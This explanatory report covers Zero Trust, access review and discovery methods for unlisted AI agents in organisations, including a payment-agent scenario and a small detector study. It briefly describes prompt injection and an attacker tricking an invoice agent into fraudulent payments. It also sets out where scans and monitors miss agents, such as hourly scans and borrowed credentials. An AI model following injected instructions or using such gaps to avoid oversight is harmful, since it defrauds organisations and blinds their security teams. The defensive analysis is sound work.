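# Zero Trust and Access Review for Autonomous AI Agents: How Undiscovered Agents Create Blind Spots

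## AI agents, Zero Trust and access review: the basics

Access control is the branch of computer security that covers which people and programs may use which data and systems. Organisations practise it in two main ways. They check requests as they arrive, for which the prevailing approach is called Zero Trust, and they periodically review the permissions they have already granted, which is called access review. Both practices developed around employees and programs that do much the same thing every time. Organisations now also give access to AI agents, which are programs that work out their own steps towards a goal and carry them out in other systems. Some of these agents run without appearing on any list the organisation keeps. How these unlisted agents affect the two controls depends on how agents, Zero Trust and access review normally work.

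### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software in which an AI model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. The model is usually a large language model, which on its own can only take in text and produce text. The program around it supplies the tools, which are functions such as "search this mailbox" or "create this payment". The program sends the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model replies with the name of a tool and the details to use. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies that the task is finished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop.

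The tools need credentials to reach protected systems. A credential is a password, key, certificate or token that proves an identity or carries a permission. An agent can plan a payment without one, but it needs one to make the payment.

A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but it leaves the acting to a person. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written in 2026 with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes generative AI as producing text or images for a person to use, and agents as acting through other software without waiting for a person. If a chatbot misreads an email, the result is a bad draft on the screen, but an agent with access to the mailbox may already have sent it. Some systems fall in between, and Booth and colleagues exclude one common kind from their project, models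 that look up documents before they answer.

The difference between an agent and a fixed script is less obvious, since a script that copies invoices every night also holds credentials and runs unattended. But a programmer wrote the script's steps in advance, so anyone who can read the code can list the systems it will touch. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. The assistant can process the records itself or pass them to a hosted service. The recipient gets a report either way, but using the hosted service discloses the records to another party, and permission to read a record does not include permission to disclose it. Nobody chose between these routes when the assistant received its access. The model chooses while it works, based on text that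 mixes its instructions with whatever it has just read. This makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants instructions in an email or a web page and the agent follows them.

### How an agent holds access

When a system receives a request, authentication verifies the requester's identity, and authorisation determines what that requester may do. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, breaks authorisation into four parts: who is asking, what action they want to take, on which resource, and under what conditions. For example, a clerk might be allowed to read a supplier's record but not to change it, or to change it only during working hours.

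Agents can get access in several ways, which differ mainly in whose name appears in the log. An organisation can give an agent its own identity, with a certificate or token that no person or other program uses. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this for every agent. The Coalition for Secure AI would give each running copy of an agent a separate identity, so that investigators can trace an action to the copy that performed it.

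Many organisations already have service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person. A service account works well enough for a single predictable program, but when several programs share one, the log does not show which of them took an action. In one of the coalition's failure scenarios, an attacker tricks an invoice agent into altering supplier records and starting fraudulent payments, all under a shared technical account.

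An API is the interface through which one program calls another, and an API key is a string of characters that the calling program attaches to each call. In NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that a key does not prove identity, because anyone with a copy can make the call. They also note that a key usually gives access to the whole service instead of only the part the agent needs. People leave keys in configuration files and logs, where others can find them.

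An agent can also use a token issued to a person, usually through the OAuth standard. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes the sequence. The person signs in and consents, and an authorisation server issues a token that states what the application may do and for how long. The application then presents the token to the service that holds the data, so the person never has to share a password. If an agent merely replays the person's token, however, the service can identify only the person. The agent is then using a borrowed credential, meaning one that belongs to a person or another program and puts the agent's actions under that name. The same happens when someone types a password into an agent or runs the agent on a laptop under their own user account. Fisher and Galluzzo call sharing credentials with agents a common pattern, based on public comments and conversations with people in the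 field rather than on a count.

An OAuth extension identifies the person and the agent separately. The agent sends the authorisation server its own credential and the person's token, and receives a new token with one field for the person and another for the agent. The service that receives this new token can then verify both, according to *AI Identity* (2026). An agent may also authorise other agents to do part of the work, and the sequence from the person through each of these agents is called a delegation chain. The Coalition for Secure AI wants permissions to shrink, or at least never to grow, at each step of the chain.

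None of this is settled practice. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the industry what information an agent's identity should contain. NCCoE is the NIST centre that runs the work, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), lists the project as soliciting comments.

The standard advice for any credential is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. An administrator can work out what a script needs from its code, but may know an agent's task without knowing how the agent will carry it out. Booth and colleagues pose this problem to their readers as an open question. Zhou and Zhang explain that the first grant of access must leave the agent room to discover what the job requires while limiting what it can do with what it discovers. It is easiest to grant extra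 access just in case, but this builds up standing permissions, which stay in force whether or not anyone is using them.

### Inventory and registry

Writers often confuse inventories with registries. An inventory is the organisation's record of all the agents it knows to exist, approved or not. A registry lists only approved agents and links each one to an identity, an owner and a set of permissions. The organisation can consult it when making access decisions.

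If the security team finds an agent on a salesperson's laptop, the agent belongs in the inventory that same day. It enters the registry only once somebody has approved it, taken responsibility for it and decided what it may access. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to refuse access to any agent or key that is missing from the registry. The same rule would work poorly with an inventory, because an inventory also lists agents that nobody has approved. The guidance also calls for reconciliation, which means periodically comparing the registry with the agents actually running and resolving the differences. An undiscovered, or unlisted, agent runs with access to the organisation's systems but is missing from the inventory, and therefore from the registry too.

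### Zero Trust

For a long time organisations relied on a firewall between the internet and their internal network, and an attacker who got past it could move about freely. Remote work and cloud services then left the network without a clear boundary to defend. In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the case against trusting a machine because of where it sits on the network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust". NIST published the reference text, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), in August 2020 as Special Publication 800-207. The text remains in use, and for *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, Borchert, Howell and colleagues (2025) worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems on its principles.

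Zero Trust checks access requests against policy instead of granting access because of network location or ownership. Rose and colleagues describe this approach in seven tenets, which they present as an ideal that few organisations will fully meet.

Tenet 1 counts every data source and computing service as a resource to protect. Tenet 2 requires all communication to be secured, including traffic between two machines in the same building.

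Tenets 3, 4 and 6 cover the access decision. The organisation grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege needed for the task, and access to one resource never automatically gives access to another. The policy behind the decision is dynamic, so it can take into account the state of the device, the time of day or a departure from the user's normal behaviour. Authentication and authorisation happen before access and may be repeated during the session. Tenet 3 is looser than the definition of Zero Trust, which refers to decisions per request, because it requires them only per session and allows the check to have happened "sometime recently".

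The remaining two, tenets 5 and 7, are about monitoring and data collection. The organisation monitors the condition of all the devices and software it owns or works with, and collects as much information as it can about its network and traffic to improve its policies.

In an example similar to one that Rose and colleagues describe, a payroll clerk tries to open the human resources database from a company laptop. A small program on the laptop, called a "device agent" although it involves no AI, receives the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine for a decision. The policy administrator and policy engine together make up the policy decision point, the component that decides whether to allow a request.

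The engine weighs the request against several sources:

- a database of subjects, with their roles and privileges
- a database of devices and their known condition
- the minimum requirements for this particular resource
- reports of current threats

The organisation can set how much each source counts. Suppose the clerk has the payroll role and has signed in with a second factor, and the laptop has all its security updates. The engine approves the request and logs the decision. The administrator then sets up a channel between the program on the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The program and gateway together form the policy enforcement point, the component in the path of a request that carries out the decision. The channel carries encrypted data and closes when the clerk finishes, the session times out, or the clerk fails to sign in again when asked. If the laptop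 had been full of unpatched software, the engine might have denied the request even with the same password.

The enforcement point can apply policy only to requests that pass through it. Rose and colleagues compare it to airport security, where everyone in the boarding area is trusted equally after passing the checkpoint. The remedy is to put enforcement points as close as possible to each resource and keep the trusted area behind them small.

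The requester in this example is a person, but the 2020 NIST text uses the broader term "subject", which covers end users, applications and other non-human entities that request information from resources. The definition was written before AI agents drew much attention, but it includes an AI agent that asks for a salary record. The policy engine can therefore evaluate the agent's request by the same procedure.

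### Access review

An access review is a periodic check in which a responsible person confirms or removes existing permissions. For example, the payroll clerk's manager might do this every quarter for a team of eight. An administrator sets up the review beforehand. In Entra, Microsoft's identity system, the administrator can assign the review to the users' managers, a group's owner, chosen individuals or the users themselves, and can name a fallback reviewer for users with no manager on record. The administrator also sets how long the review stays open and how often it recurs, from weekly to annually, though an outside standard may dictate the interval.

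When the review opens, the system takes a snapshot of who has access and notifies the manager. According to Microsoft, later changes appear in the next review. The manager sees eight names, along with the software's suggestions, and approves or denies each person's continued access. Seven still run the payroll. The eighth moved to recruitment in the spring and no longer needs salary records, so the manager denies that person's access.

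The denial may not take effect at once. AdminDroid, which publishes guides for Microsoft administrators, explains that Entra removes a denied permission when the review period ends if the administrator has set results to apply automatically. Otherwise somebody has to remove it by hand, and the former payroll clerk can still open the records until then.

A list of eight names is manageable, but many reviewers face far longer ones with little information to guide them. Microsoft admits that reviews are often a "checkbox exercise" in which people approve whatever is in front of them. It has a motive to exaggerate the problem because it is promoting an AI tool that picks out doubtful cases, although it also sells the ordinary reviews it is criticizing.

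Zero Trust and access review catch different problems, as the clerk who moved to recruitment shows. Until the next review, that clerk could keep opening the salary records, and the policy engine would be right under its rules to approve each request, because it came from a known person with a healthy laptop and a valid permission. Unusual behaviour might have raised a flag, but a transfer between departments need not look unusual. Zero Trust checks requests against the rules, and the manager reviews four times a year whether the payroll permission still belongs in them. The manager cannot know that one of the seven remaining clerks will pick up malware between reviews, but the policy engine may well detect it the same day and can refuse the next request.

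## Why an unlisted agent weakens both controls

Zero trust and access review both start from a record of who has access. The policy engine checked the payroll clerk's request against a database of subjects before approving it, and the clerk's manager worked from a list of eight names. An unlisted agent is missing from that record, and the outcome of its requests depends mostly on whose credential it uses.

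### What NIST expects when the record is incomplete

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose et al.) states that the policy engine needs information about the organisation's subjects, including non-human ones such as service accounts. Without enough information to identify the subject and the resource, the engine cannot determine whether to authorise a connection. The paper therefore recommends that an organisation survey its subjects, assets, data flows and workflows before introducing Zero Trust, and keep the results up to date.

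They also predict that if the survey misses something, a business process will "most often" fail, because the engine refuses requests it has too little information about. They expect particular trouble with shadow IT, technology that people in an organisation use without the IT department managing it. Some network-based forms of Zero Trust may even make shadow IT unusable, since nobody has written it into the access rules. If they are right, an unlisted agent is mainly a nuisance to the person who set it up, because its access requests are refused and someone has to complain.

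In the same text, Rose and colleagues concede that a complete census of an organisation's assets may be impossible, so they advise building the ability to identify and assess new ones quickly as they turn up. This concession is about assets, while the requirement on the policy engine is about subjects. But an AI agent is both, because they count applications as assets. The policy engine is therefore supposed to have a record of every agent, although the organisation may be unable to list them all. Rose and colleagues come close to this problem in a passage on a US government monitoring programme, where they say agencies need to find out who is using their networks, including non-human entities "that may be performing autonomous actions".

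The prediction that requests will be refused holds for an unknown server that somebody has plugged into the office network, because the server makes requests under its own name, which no rule covers. An AI agent may behave quite differently.

### One payment request with three different credentials

Suppose an accounts analyst is tired of typing in invoices and writes a script to do it. The script opens the mailbox where suppliers send invoices and passes the text of each one to a language model, along with a list of tools. The model can look up the supplier, compare the invoice with the original order, email the supplier about a missing detail or enter a payment. It keeps choosing tools until it has dealt with the invoice, which makes the script an AI agent. The analyst means no harm but runs the script on a company laptop without having told anyone about it.

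The agent tries to enter a payment of €4,200 to a paper supplier. A gateway in front of the payments system, acting as the policy enforcement point, forwards the request to the policy decision point.

#### With an identity of its own

Suppose the analyst has created a certificate for the agent but has not registered the agent anywhere. The decision point finds no matching subject in its database. The organisation practises default deny, refusing every request that no rule allows, so the gateway blocks the payment and the log records an attempt with an unknown certificate. The paper supplier does not get paid that morning. Rose and colleagues predict both the blocked request and the failed business process.

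The refusal also gives the security team a lead, because the log shows an unknown certificate on a particular analyst's laptop. But the analyst sees an error message, and can clear it either by registering the agent, which may take a form, an approval and a few days, or by giving it a credential that already works, which takes a minute. In its August blog post, NIST warns that credential sharing among consumers will keep spreading unless the secure way to use an agent is also the easy way. The same is probably true of an analyst with forty unpaid invoices.

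#### With the analyst's token

The analyst now signs in to the payments system as usual, with a password and a second factor, and copies the resulting bearer token into the script. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that anyone who has such a token can use it without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The agent attaches the token and repeats its request. The decision point identifies the requester as a known analyst with permission to enter payments, working on an updated company laptop during office hours, and approves the request. The log records a payment of €4,200 entered by the analyst at 9:14.

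No component has malfunctioned. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard for trading one token for another, calls it impersonation when one party acts under another's identity in this way. Under the standard, an authorisation server grants the impersonation and can limit it to a narrow purpose, a short time or a single use. Nobody set such limits for the invoice agent, so it can do whatever the analyst's token allows until the token expires.

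*The Agent Identity Problem*, Valenzuela's article for the security training organisation SANS, points out that a compromised agent can present a valid identity, a trusted device and a normal source address. An uncompromised agent passes access checks on the same evidence. Enterprise Security Tech's report on government guidance also mentions compromised agents that approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit log.

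Rose and colleagues foresaw a similar problem. They concede that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach anything the account is allowed to reach, and give the example of someone who has a human resources employee's credentials and laptop. The invoice agent has the analyst's credentials and laptop without having had to steal them.

A zero trust system's main defence is to have the decision point check the subject's recent history. If a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, the system might send an alert when the number suddenly passes 100. It could also catch an unlisted invoice agent using an analyst's account if the agent entered forty payments in three minutes, when the analyst usually takes a day. It would be less likely to notice if the agent spread those payments over the day. And if the agent was already running when the organisation recorded normal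 activity, the analyst's normal pattern already includes the agent's speed.

Even a successful alert may not stop the agent. One response that Rose and colleagues suggest is to require stronger proof of identity, but the analyst at the laptop can supply it, and the agent then carries on.

#### With a shared service account

Suppose instead that the analyst finds the password of a service account in a shared folder. Three programs already use the account: an import from the ordering system, a nightly transfer to the bank and a reporting tool. The account has permission to enter payments because the import enters them. When the agent uses the account to enter a payment, the decision point recognises the account and approves the request, and the log records the request under the service account's name.

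The account has no second factor because nobody is there to supply one when the programs run at night. Rose and colleagues note that software that helps run a Zero Trust system may have the same weakness, needing only an API key where a person would have to pass multifactor authentication.

If the payment turns out to be wrong, the analyst's token would at least lead investigators to the person who can explain the script. The service account leads them to the owners of three programs, none of whom entered the payment, which delays the investigation.

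On the other hand, the agent may be easier to detect on a service account than on the analyst's. Valenzuela notes that service accounts usually perform one function at regular times from consistent addresses. If the import always runs at midnight from the same server, a decision point that keeps a history could flag a payment made from a laptop at 9:14. Detection gets harder as more programs share the account, because each one widens the range of normal behaviour.

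### Which Zero Trust tenets still hold

Most of the seven tenets hold in some form in all three cases, as the table shows. The cases differ in whom or what the tenets hold for.

| Tenet | Agent's own identity: refused | Analyst's token: allowed | Shared service account: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: protect every resource and secure all communication | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| 3: grant access per session, with least privilege | Holds | Per session, but with all the access the token carries | Per session, but with the combined access of three programs |
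| 4: decide by dynamic policy | Holds | Holds for the analyst and the laptop, but leaves out the script | Holds for the account, but leaves out the script |
| 5: monitor all devices and software | Holds for the laptop, not for the script | Holds for the laptop, not for the script | Holds for the laptop, not for the script |
| 6: authenticate and authorise before access | Holds | Holds for the analyst | Holds for the account, with a weaker credential |
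| 7: collect information and use it to improve security | Holds, and the log contains a lead | The log names the wrong actor | The log names no particular actor |

After either of the two approved payments, the organisation could truthfully tell an auditor that it had authenticated the requester, applied its policy and logged the decision. But those steps covered only the analyst or the service account, and nobody assessed the program that chose the payment.

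The agent most clearly undermines least privilege. It only needs to read invoices, look up suppliers and orders, and enter payments. If the analyst can also change a supplier's bank details, the token lets the agent do so too. The damage to tenet 7 is slower. Logs that mix the analyst's actions with the agent's give the organisation a false picture of how the analyst works, which it then uses to judge later requests.

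The Nextgov opinion piece *Federal zero trust faces challenges with AI agents* (2026) argues that the principles of Zero Trust are right but that US federal agencies have built their systems around human users, who log in and click at human speed. It predicts that these systems "will not survive contact with AI agents". That is too sweeping, since a system built for people would still refuse an agent that used an unregistered certificate. But the criticism fits the case of the analyst's token, where the system can confirm that the analyst signed in that morning but not that the analyst is entering payments at 9:14.

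### How much an access review can reach

Under default deny, a gateway can refuse a request from an unknown agent. Access review has no equivalent, because the reviewer checks only the agents on the list. The review counts as complete even if an agent is missing from it.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Call a permission "bad" if the agent does not need it for its task. Let *c* be the share of agents that are on the list, and *d* the share of bad permissions that reviewers catch among those they see. If all agents have equally many bad permissions, then

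share of bad permissions removed = *c* × *d*

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 agents, each with one bad permission. The reviewers' list contains 300 of the agents, and reviewers catch 80% of those agents' bad permissions. They remove 240, or 24% of the total (0.3 × 0.8), and 760 remain.

The organisation might respond by reviewing more often. If a second review catches 80% of the 60 bad permissions that the first one missed, it removes another 48 and brings the total share removed to 28.8%. After *k* reviews the share removed is *c* × (1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*), which approaches 30% but never exceeds it. Real reviews would probably approach that limit more slowly, because a reviewer who misjudged a permission in March may well misjudge it again in June.

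Frequent reviews shorten the time that listed agents keep bad permissions. Valenzuela argues that traditional audit schedules cannot keep up with agents that people can deploy and copy in seconds. But if 300 agents are listed and 700 are not, even a daily review leaves the permissions of those 700 unchanged.

Even reviewers who caught every bad permission on the listed agents would remove only 30% of the total. The organisation could get the same result with its existing reviewers by adding 75 agents to the list, since 80% of 375 is 300. With all 1,000 agents on the list, the existing reviewers would remove 80%.

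The value of *c* in a real organisation is hard to estimate. Valenzuela cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents, but that figure does not measure how complete the inventories were.

The assumption that bad permissions are spread equally is also doubtful. Someone looked at the listed agents before approving them, whereas the unlisted ones may have kept whatever access was convenient at the start. If each unlisted agent had two bad permissions, the total would be 1,700, and removing 240 would eliminate only 14% of them. But unlisted agents could also have fewer bad permissions than listed ones, if most were small experiments with little access. If they averaged half a bad permission each, the review would remove 37% of the total.

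The formula also treats each agent as having its own permissions, which is not true when the invoice agent uses the analyst's token. The permissions it uses are reviewed under the analyst's name. The manager sees that the analyst can read the invoice mailbox and enter payments, and confirms the permissions because people in accounts need to do both. This decision is correct for the analyst, but it also leaves the agent's access in place until the next review. A careful manager might check whether anyone still uses the permissions, and would find activity every day, some of it the agent's. Removing them would stop both the agent and the analyst from working.

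Reviewing the analyst's access is still useful, because an agent using the analyst's token can never do more than the analyst can. If the analyst moves to another department and the manager removes the payments permission, the agent loses it too. A service account never changes department, so its permissions are never removed for that reason. Its owner, if it has one, will keep confirming its access as long as the import from the ordering system depends on it.

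An agent with its own unregistered identity has no permissions to review until a system accepts it. A team that administers its own cloud service may issue the agent a key without telling anyone. The service then recognises the agent, but the organisation's inventory does not list it, so a review based on that inventory misses it. According to Valenzuela, engineering teams typically deploy agents where the security team cannot see them.

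### Would default deny make a list of agents unnecessary?

Someone who runs a strict Zero Trust system might object that concern about inventories is misplaced, since they are always out of date. If every resource refuses credentials it does not recognise, the organisation needs to know only what it allows, and unknown agents can run without reaching anything.

Default deny gave the agent with its own certificate no access, and nobody had to find the agent first. The decision point needed only a record of approved identities, which is much easier to maintain than a record of everything that runs. Default deny therefore worked without an agent inventory, which Valenzuela calls the prerequisite for every control that follows. Valenzuela also proposes that an agent missing from the inventory should not run in production. An organisation needs something like default deny to enforce that rule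 against agents it has not found.

However, it is hard to make every resource refuse unknown credentials. Rose and colleagues want resources to be reachable only through an enforcement point, but they expect most organisations to combine Zero Trust with older, perimeter-based security for an indefinite period. They also suggest that a new Zero Trust system might first run in a reporting-only mode, granting most requests while administrators compare the logs with the policy. This is reasonable because first drafts of a policy often lock out people who need access, but an unknown agent may also get in during this period. An organisation can close these gaps gradually by extending enforcement to more systems.

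Extending the same check to more systems would not have stopped the other two payments, because the payments system recognised the analyst's token and the service account. Default deny does not block a recognised credential, even when the wrong party is using it.

A defender of default deny could reply that the payments system should have checked more than the credential. The 2020 NIST text (Rose et al.) supports this reply. It defines a subject as a combination of user, application and device, and the policy engine can check whether the requesting application is on an approved list. In one of its designs, approved applications run in isolated compartments on the laptop, and the enforcement point refuses requests from any other program. It would then refuse the invoice agent's request, even with the analyst's token.

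NIST's blog post recommends another partial remedy: tokens that work only with a cryptographic key held by the program that obtained them, so that a copied token is useless on its own. Splitting up the shared service account would also help. If the import, the bank transfer and the reporting tool each had their own identity and a key that other programs could not copy, the invoice agent could not pass as any of them. An organisation that took both steps could block the invoice agent without knowing it existed.

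These checks are difficult to apply everywhere. Somebody has to maintain and secure the isolated applications on every device. Rose and colleagues describe another design that needs no software on the user's device, but it reveals little about the device making the request. Many cloud services do not let customers install their own enforcement components, so the customer has to base its policy on the requester's identity, which the agent has borrowed. Tying a token to a key works best against someone who copies the token to another machine. A script running on the same laptop under the analyst's account may also be able to use the key, depending on how the laptop protects it.

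An agent can also pass the application check by operating an approved application. If the analyst signs in to the payments system in the company's standard browser and lets an agent control the browser, the user, the application and the device are all on the approved lists. Unusual speed might still reveal the agent. Otherwise, the organisation has to find it by some means other than the access decision.

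Even perfect default deny would not solve the review problem for permissions already granted. Once a team issues an agent a key in the team's own cloud service, the service recognises the key and accepts it until somebody cancels it. A reviewer can question that permission only if the agent, or at least its key, appears on a list.

How Zero Trust should work for agents is still an open question in NIST's project on agent identity, according to Booth and colleagues. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would focus on organisations that can already see and control the agents in their systems. The accounts analyst's employer could not apply the resulting guidance to the invoice agent until somebody found it.

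## How to find agents, and what each method misses

The accounts analyst's unlisted invoice agent still leaves traces. A script runs on a laptop, the laptop exchanges data with a model provider, somebody probably pays for the model, and the analyst knows about the agent. These traces are in different places, so a security team has to search several. Most teams would begin with the laptops, which they can search automatically, and leave reading invoices and asking colleagues until last.

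### Scanning laptops and desktops

Security software on a laptop can list its installed programs, running processes and open connections. CrowdStrike, which sells such software, reports finding AI in desktop applications, browser extensions, programming tools and model files. It also finds MCP servers, small programs that offer tools to an agent through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a CrowdStrike customer that had approved 300 agents and found 18,000.

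Organisations that use Microsoft Defender for Endpoint may already have a scan of this kind, which is still in preview. Microsoft's documentation lists 23 supported agents, including the coding tool Claude Code, the ChatGPT desktop application and OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own machine. Defender shows one entry for each combination of user, device and agent type. If an analyst runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender shows a single entry, so the number of entries is not the number of running copies.

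The scan needs no extra installation, but Microsoft requires a Plan 2 licence, a device enrolled in Defender and a supported version of Windows. Microsoft's antivirus must also be running in active mode, so an organisation that relies on another company's antivirus may get no results. In a blog post, Microsoft also lists macOS as covered, but macOS does not appear in the requirements. The feature only discovers agents and raises no alerts about them, so somebody has to read the list.

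Defender would miss the invoice agent because it looks for named products, and the analyst's script has no product name. The laptop's software list would show Python, the language the script is written in, but so would the list for anyone else who writes scripts.

### Six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tried to find home-made agents as well as products. They built Agent Detector, a free program that scans Windows laptops, and sorted the evidence it can use into six layers:

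- software identity, such as a program's name, its location and the company that signed it
- runtime structure, meaning the command that started a process and the other processes it has started
- network connections and the service at the other end
- installation records, including extensions and packages
- configuration, such as settings folders and lists of MCP servers
- history, which covers the traces Windows keeps of programs that have run

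They also divided agents and related software into nine classes. The table gives the layers that they consider the main evidence for each class.

| Class | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | All layers except installation |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | All layers except runtime |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor | All layers except runtime |
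| Agents and assistants inside other editors | GitHub Copilot | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama | All six layers |
| Browsers and extensions with agents | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop | Runtime, network |
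| Supporting infrastructure | MCP servers | Runtime, configuration |

The classes overlap, since a coding agent can run inside an editor and start several MCP servers. But agents leave less evidence the less they resemble products. On Canale's workstation, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A short Python agent written for the study left evidence in two, a connection to a model provider and a shell (the program that carries out typed commands), and both disappear when the script stops.

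### Behavioural twins

Security software often catches unknown malware by its behaviour, such as a document editor opening a shell. A similar rule for agents would look for programs that keep a connection to a remote service and run commands between messages. Canale and Soulis argue that such a rule will also catch ordinary programs. For example, npm, a tool programmers use to install packages, also downloads data over an encrypted connection and runs commands.

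They state the problem formally. Everything a detector can observe about a running program *p* is a pair:

*x*(*p*) = (*β*(*p*), *ι*(*p*))

Here *β* is behaviour, such as which processes the program starts and when it opens connections, and *ι* is identity, meaning the names of the program and the remote services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) but *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*). For any detector *f* that uses only *β*, *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector either misses *a* or wrongly flags *b*.

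A script that contacts a model provider every few seconds and passes commands to a shell can have a twin that contacts a public package index instead. The twin does ordinary automation but has the same pattern of processes and connections.

The result follows from the definition, and Canale and Soulis call it trivial. It leaves open how closely real agents resemble real automation. A model's reply usually arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent may run its next command just after the stream ends. A detector could measure that timing, which counts as behaviour under their definition. No behavioural detector can distinguish an agent from automation that behaves identically, but a richer one might still do well on the programs people actually run.

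Agent Detector avoids the problem by combining behaviour with identity, reporting a probable agent when a process is connected to a known model service and has also started a shell. It recognises the service from address ranges that some providers reserve for their models, or from the laptop's temporary record of recent domain name lookups. Its catalogue covers 39 tools and has 184 entries for model services.

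### Testing the detector on one laptop

The test ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads on a single Windows 11 laptop. The agents made no real use of a model. Most contacted a provider every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell, which left the traces the detector checks for at no cost. The components were AI software that does not count as an agent, such as an MCP server running alone. The benign workloads were three behavioural twins, five routine programming jobs and a loop of harmless commands that had inherited an AI-related setting.

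Canale and Soulis let each case settle for eight seconds, then observed it for 24 seconds while Agent Detector scanned three times. They ran the whole set five times with standard user rights and five times as administrator. They compared Agent Detector with a search for product names and with two rules that used only behaviour. The table shows what each method flagged in most of the standard-user runs.

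| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | AI components found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Any process with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. They missed an agent that used a model on the laptop itself and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell. With administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents and again flagged nothing benign.

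The detector's perfect score overstates how well it works. Two of the 12 agents appeared in only three of the five runs. Earlier versions had failed on five of the cases, and Canale and Soulis fixed the detector before the final runs, so its success on those cases shows that the fixes worked but is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. The scans also ran within seconds of each agent's start, while the laptop still had a record of which service it had looked up.

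That memory matters because many providers share their servers' addresses with unrelated websites. In a separate experiment, agents kept connections open to four such providers for six minutes. The detector recognised the provider in 168 of 288 scans, but never after 295 seconds. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that holds one of these connections open for an hour.

Another experiment used an intermittent agent, which contacted its provider every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. Of 40 scans at random moments, 15 detected it. If hourly scans each had that chance independently, an agent busy throughout an eight-hour day would have about a 98% chance of being detected at least once (1 − 0.625⁸). But an agent that works for ten minutes a day is running during an hourly scan only about one day in six. Its chance of detection is about 6% a day, and after 20 working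 days there is still more than a one-in-four chance that no scan has detected it.

Scanning on a fixed schedule can make intermittent agents even easier to miss. In the administrator runs, the scans missed the intermittent agent all five times because its connections closed just before them. A scan that always runs on the hour could likewise miss an invoice agent that starts at 9:14 each morning.

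Even a test this small can show that a method fails, because one twin is enough to prove that a rule cannot separate it from its agent. The detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a Linux system hosted by Windows, and one whose model service was missing from the catalogue. The test cannot show what share of a company's agents the detector would find. With 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 74% to 100%, and that assumes the 12 are a fair sample of real agents. The number of false alarms also depends heavily on which nine workloads Canale and Soulis chose. On the workstation itself, Agent Detector reported the right status for all nine tools they checked, but the script they used for comparison read much the same evidence.

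The invoice agent would be harder to detect than most of the 12. It calls the mailbox and the payments system from its own process, so it may never open a shell. If its provider has a reserved address range, as Anthropic does, the detector would report a Python program that uses a model, the same kind of finding it gave for the test component that called a model but had no tools. Somebody would have to read the script to learn that it can pay suppliers. If the provider shares its addresses, the finding would fall below the detector's threshold for notifying the user.

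A scan took about 154 milliseconds, so running it every hour uses less than ten seconds of processor time a day. Maintaining the catalogue takes more effort. An earlier version lacked one of Anthropic's address ranges, and another wrongly reported traces of GitHub's command-line agent because a different GitHub product had started using the same folder. Continuous monitoring, which Canale and Soulis did not test, would catch more short-lived agents than an hourly scan but would require storing far more data. Neither method covers personal laptops that the organisation does not manage.

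### Network records

Many organisations route web traffic through a gateway that records which services people contact, and a team that already has one can search its records quickly. In the State University of New York's procedure, *AI Usage Discovery Process with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management* (2026), staff open a dashboard, extend the period beyond the default 24 hours, and filter first for artificial intelligence and then for MCP servers. The results show which services people use, who uses them and how much data they send and receive.

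Gateway logs can reveal an agent on a device that no endpoint scan covers, if the agent's traffic passes through the gateway. The logs show a connection to an AI provider but not which program opened it. If the analyst's employer has approved an assistant from the same provider, the invoice agent's traffic may look like use of that assistant. An upload every time an invoice arrives might stand out, but only if someone is looking at that analyst's traffic.

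Laptops often leave the office network, and an agent that uses a model stored on the laptop sends nothing to a provider. The gateway also has to recognise the service. According to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft's network discovery tool can discover only the applications in its catalogue of more than 31,000. Newer encryption can also hide the name of the site a laptop is contacting, though not always its address.

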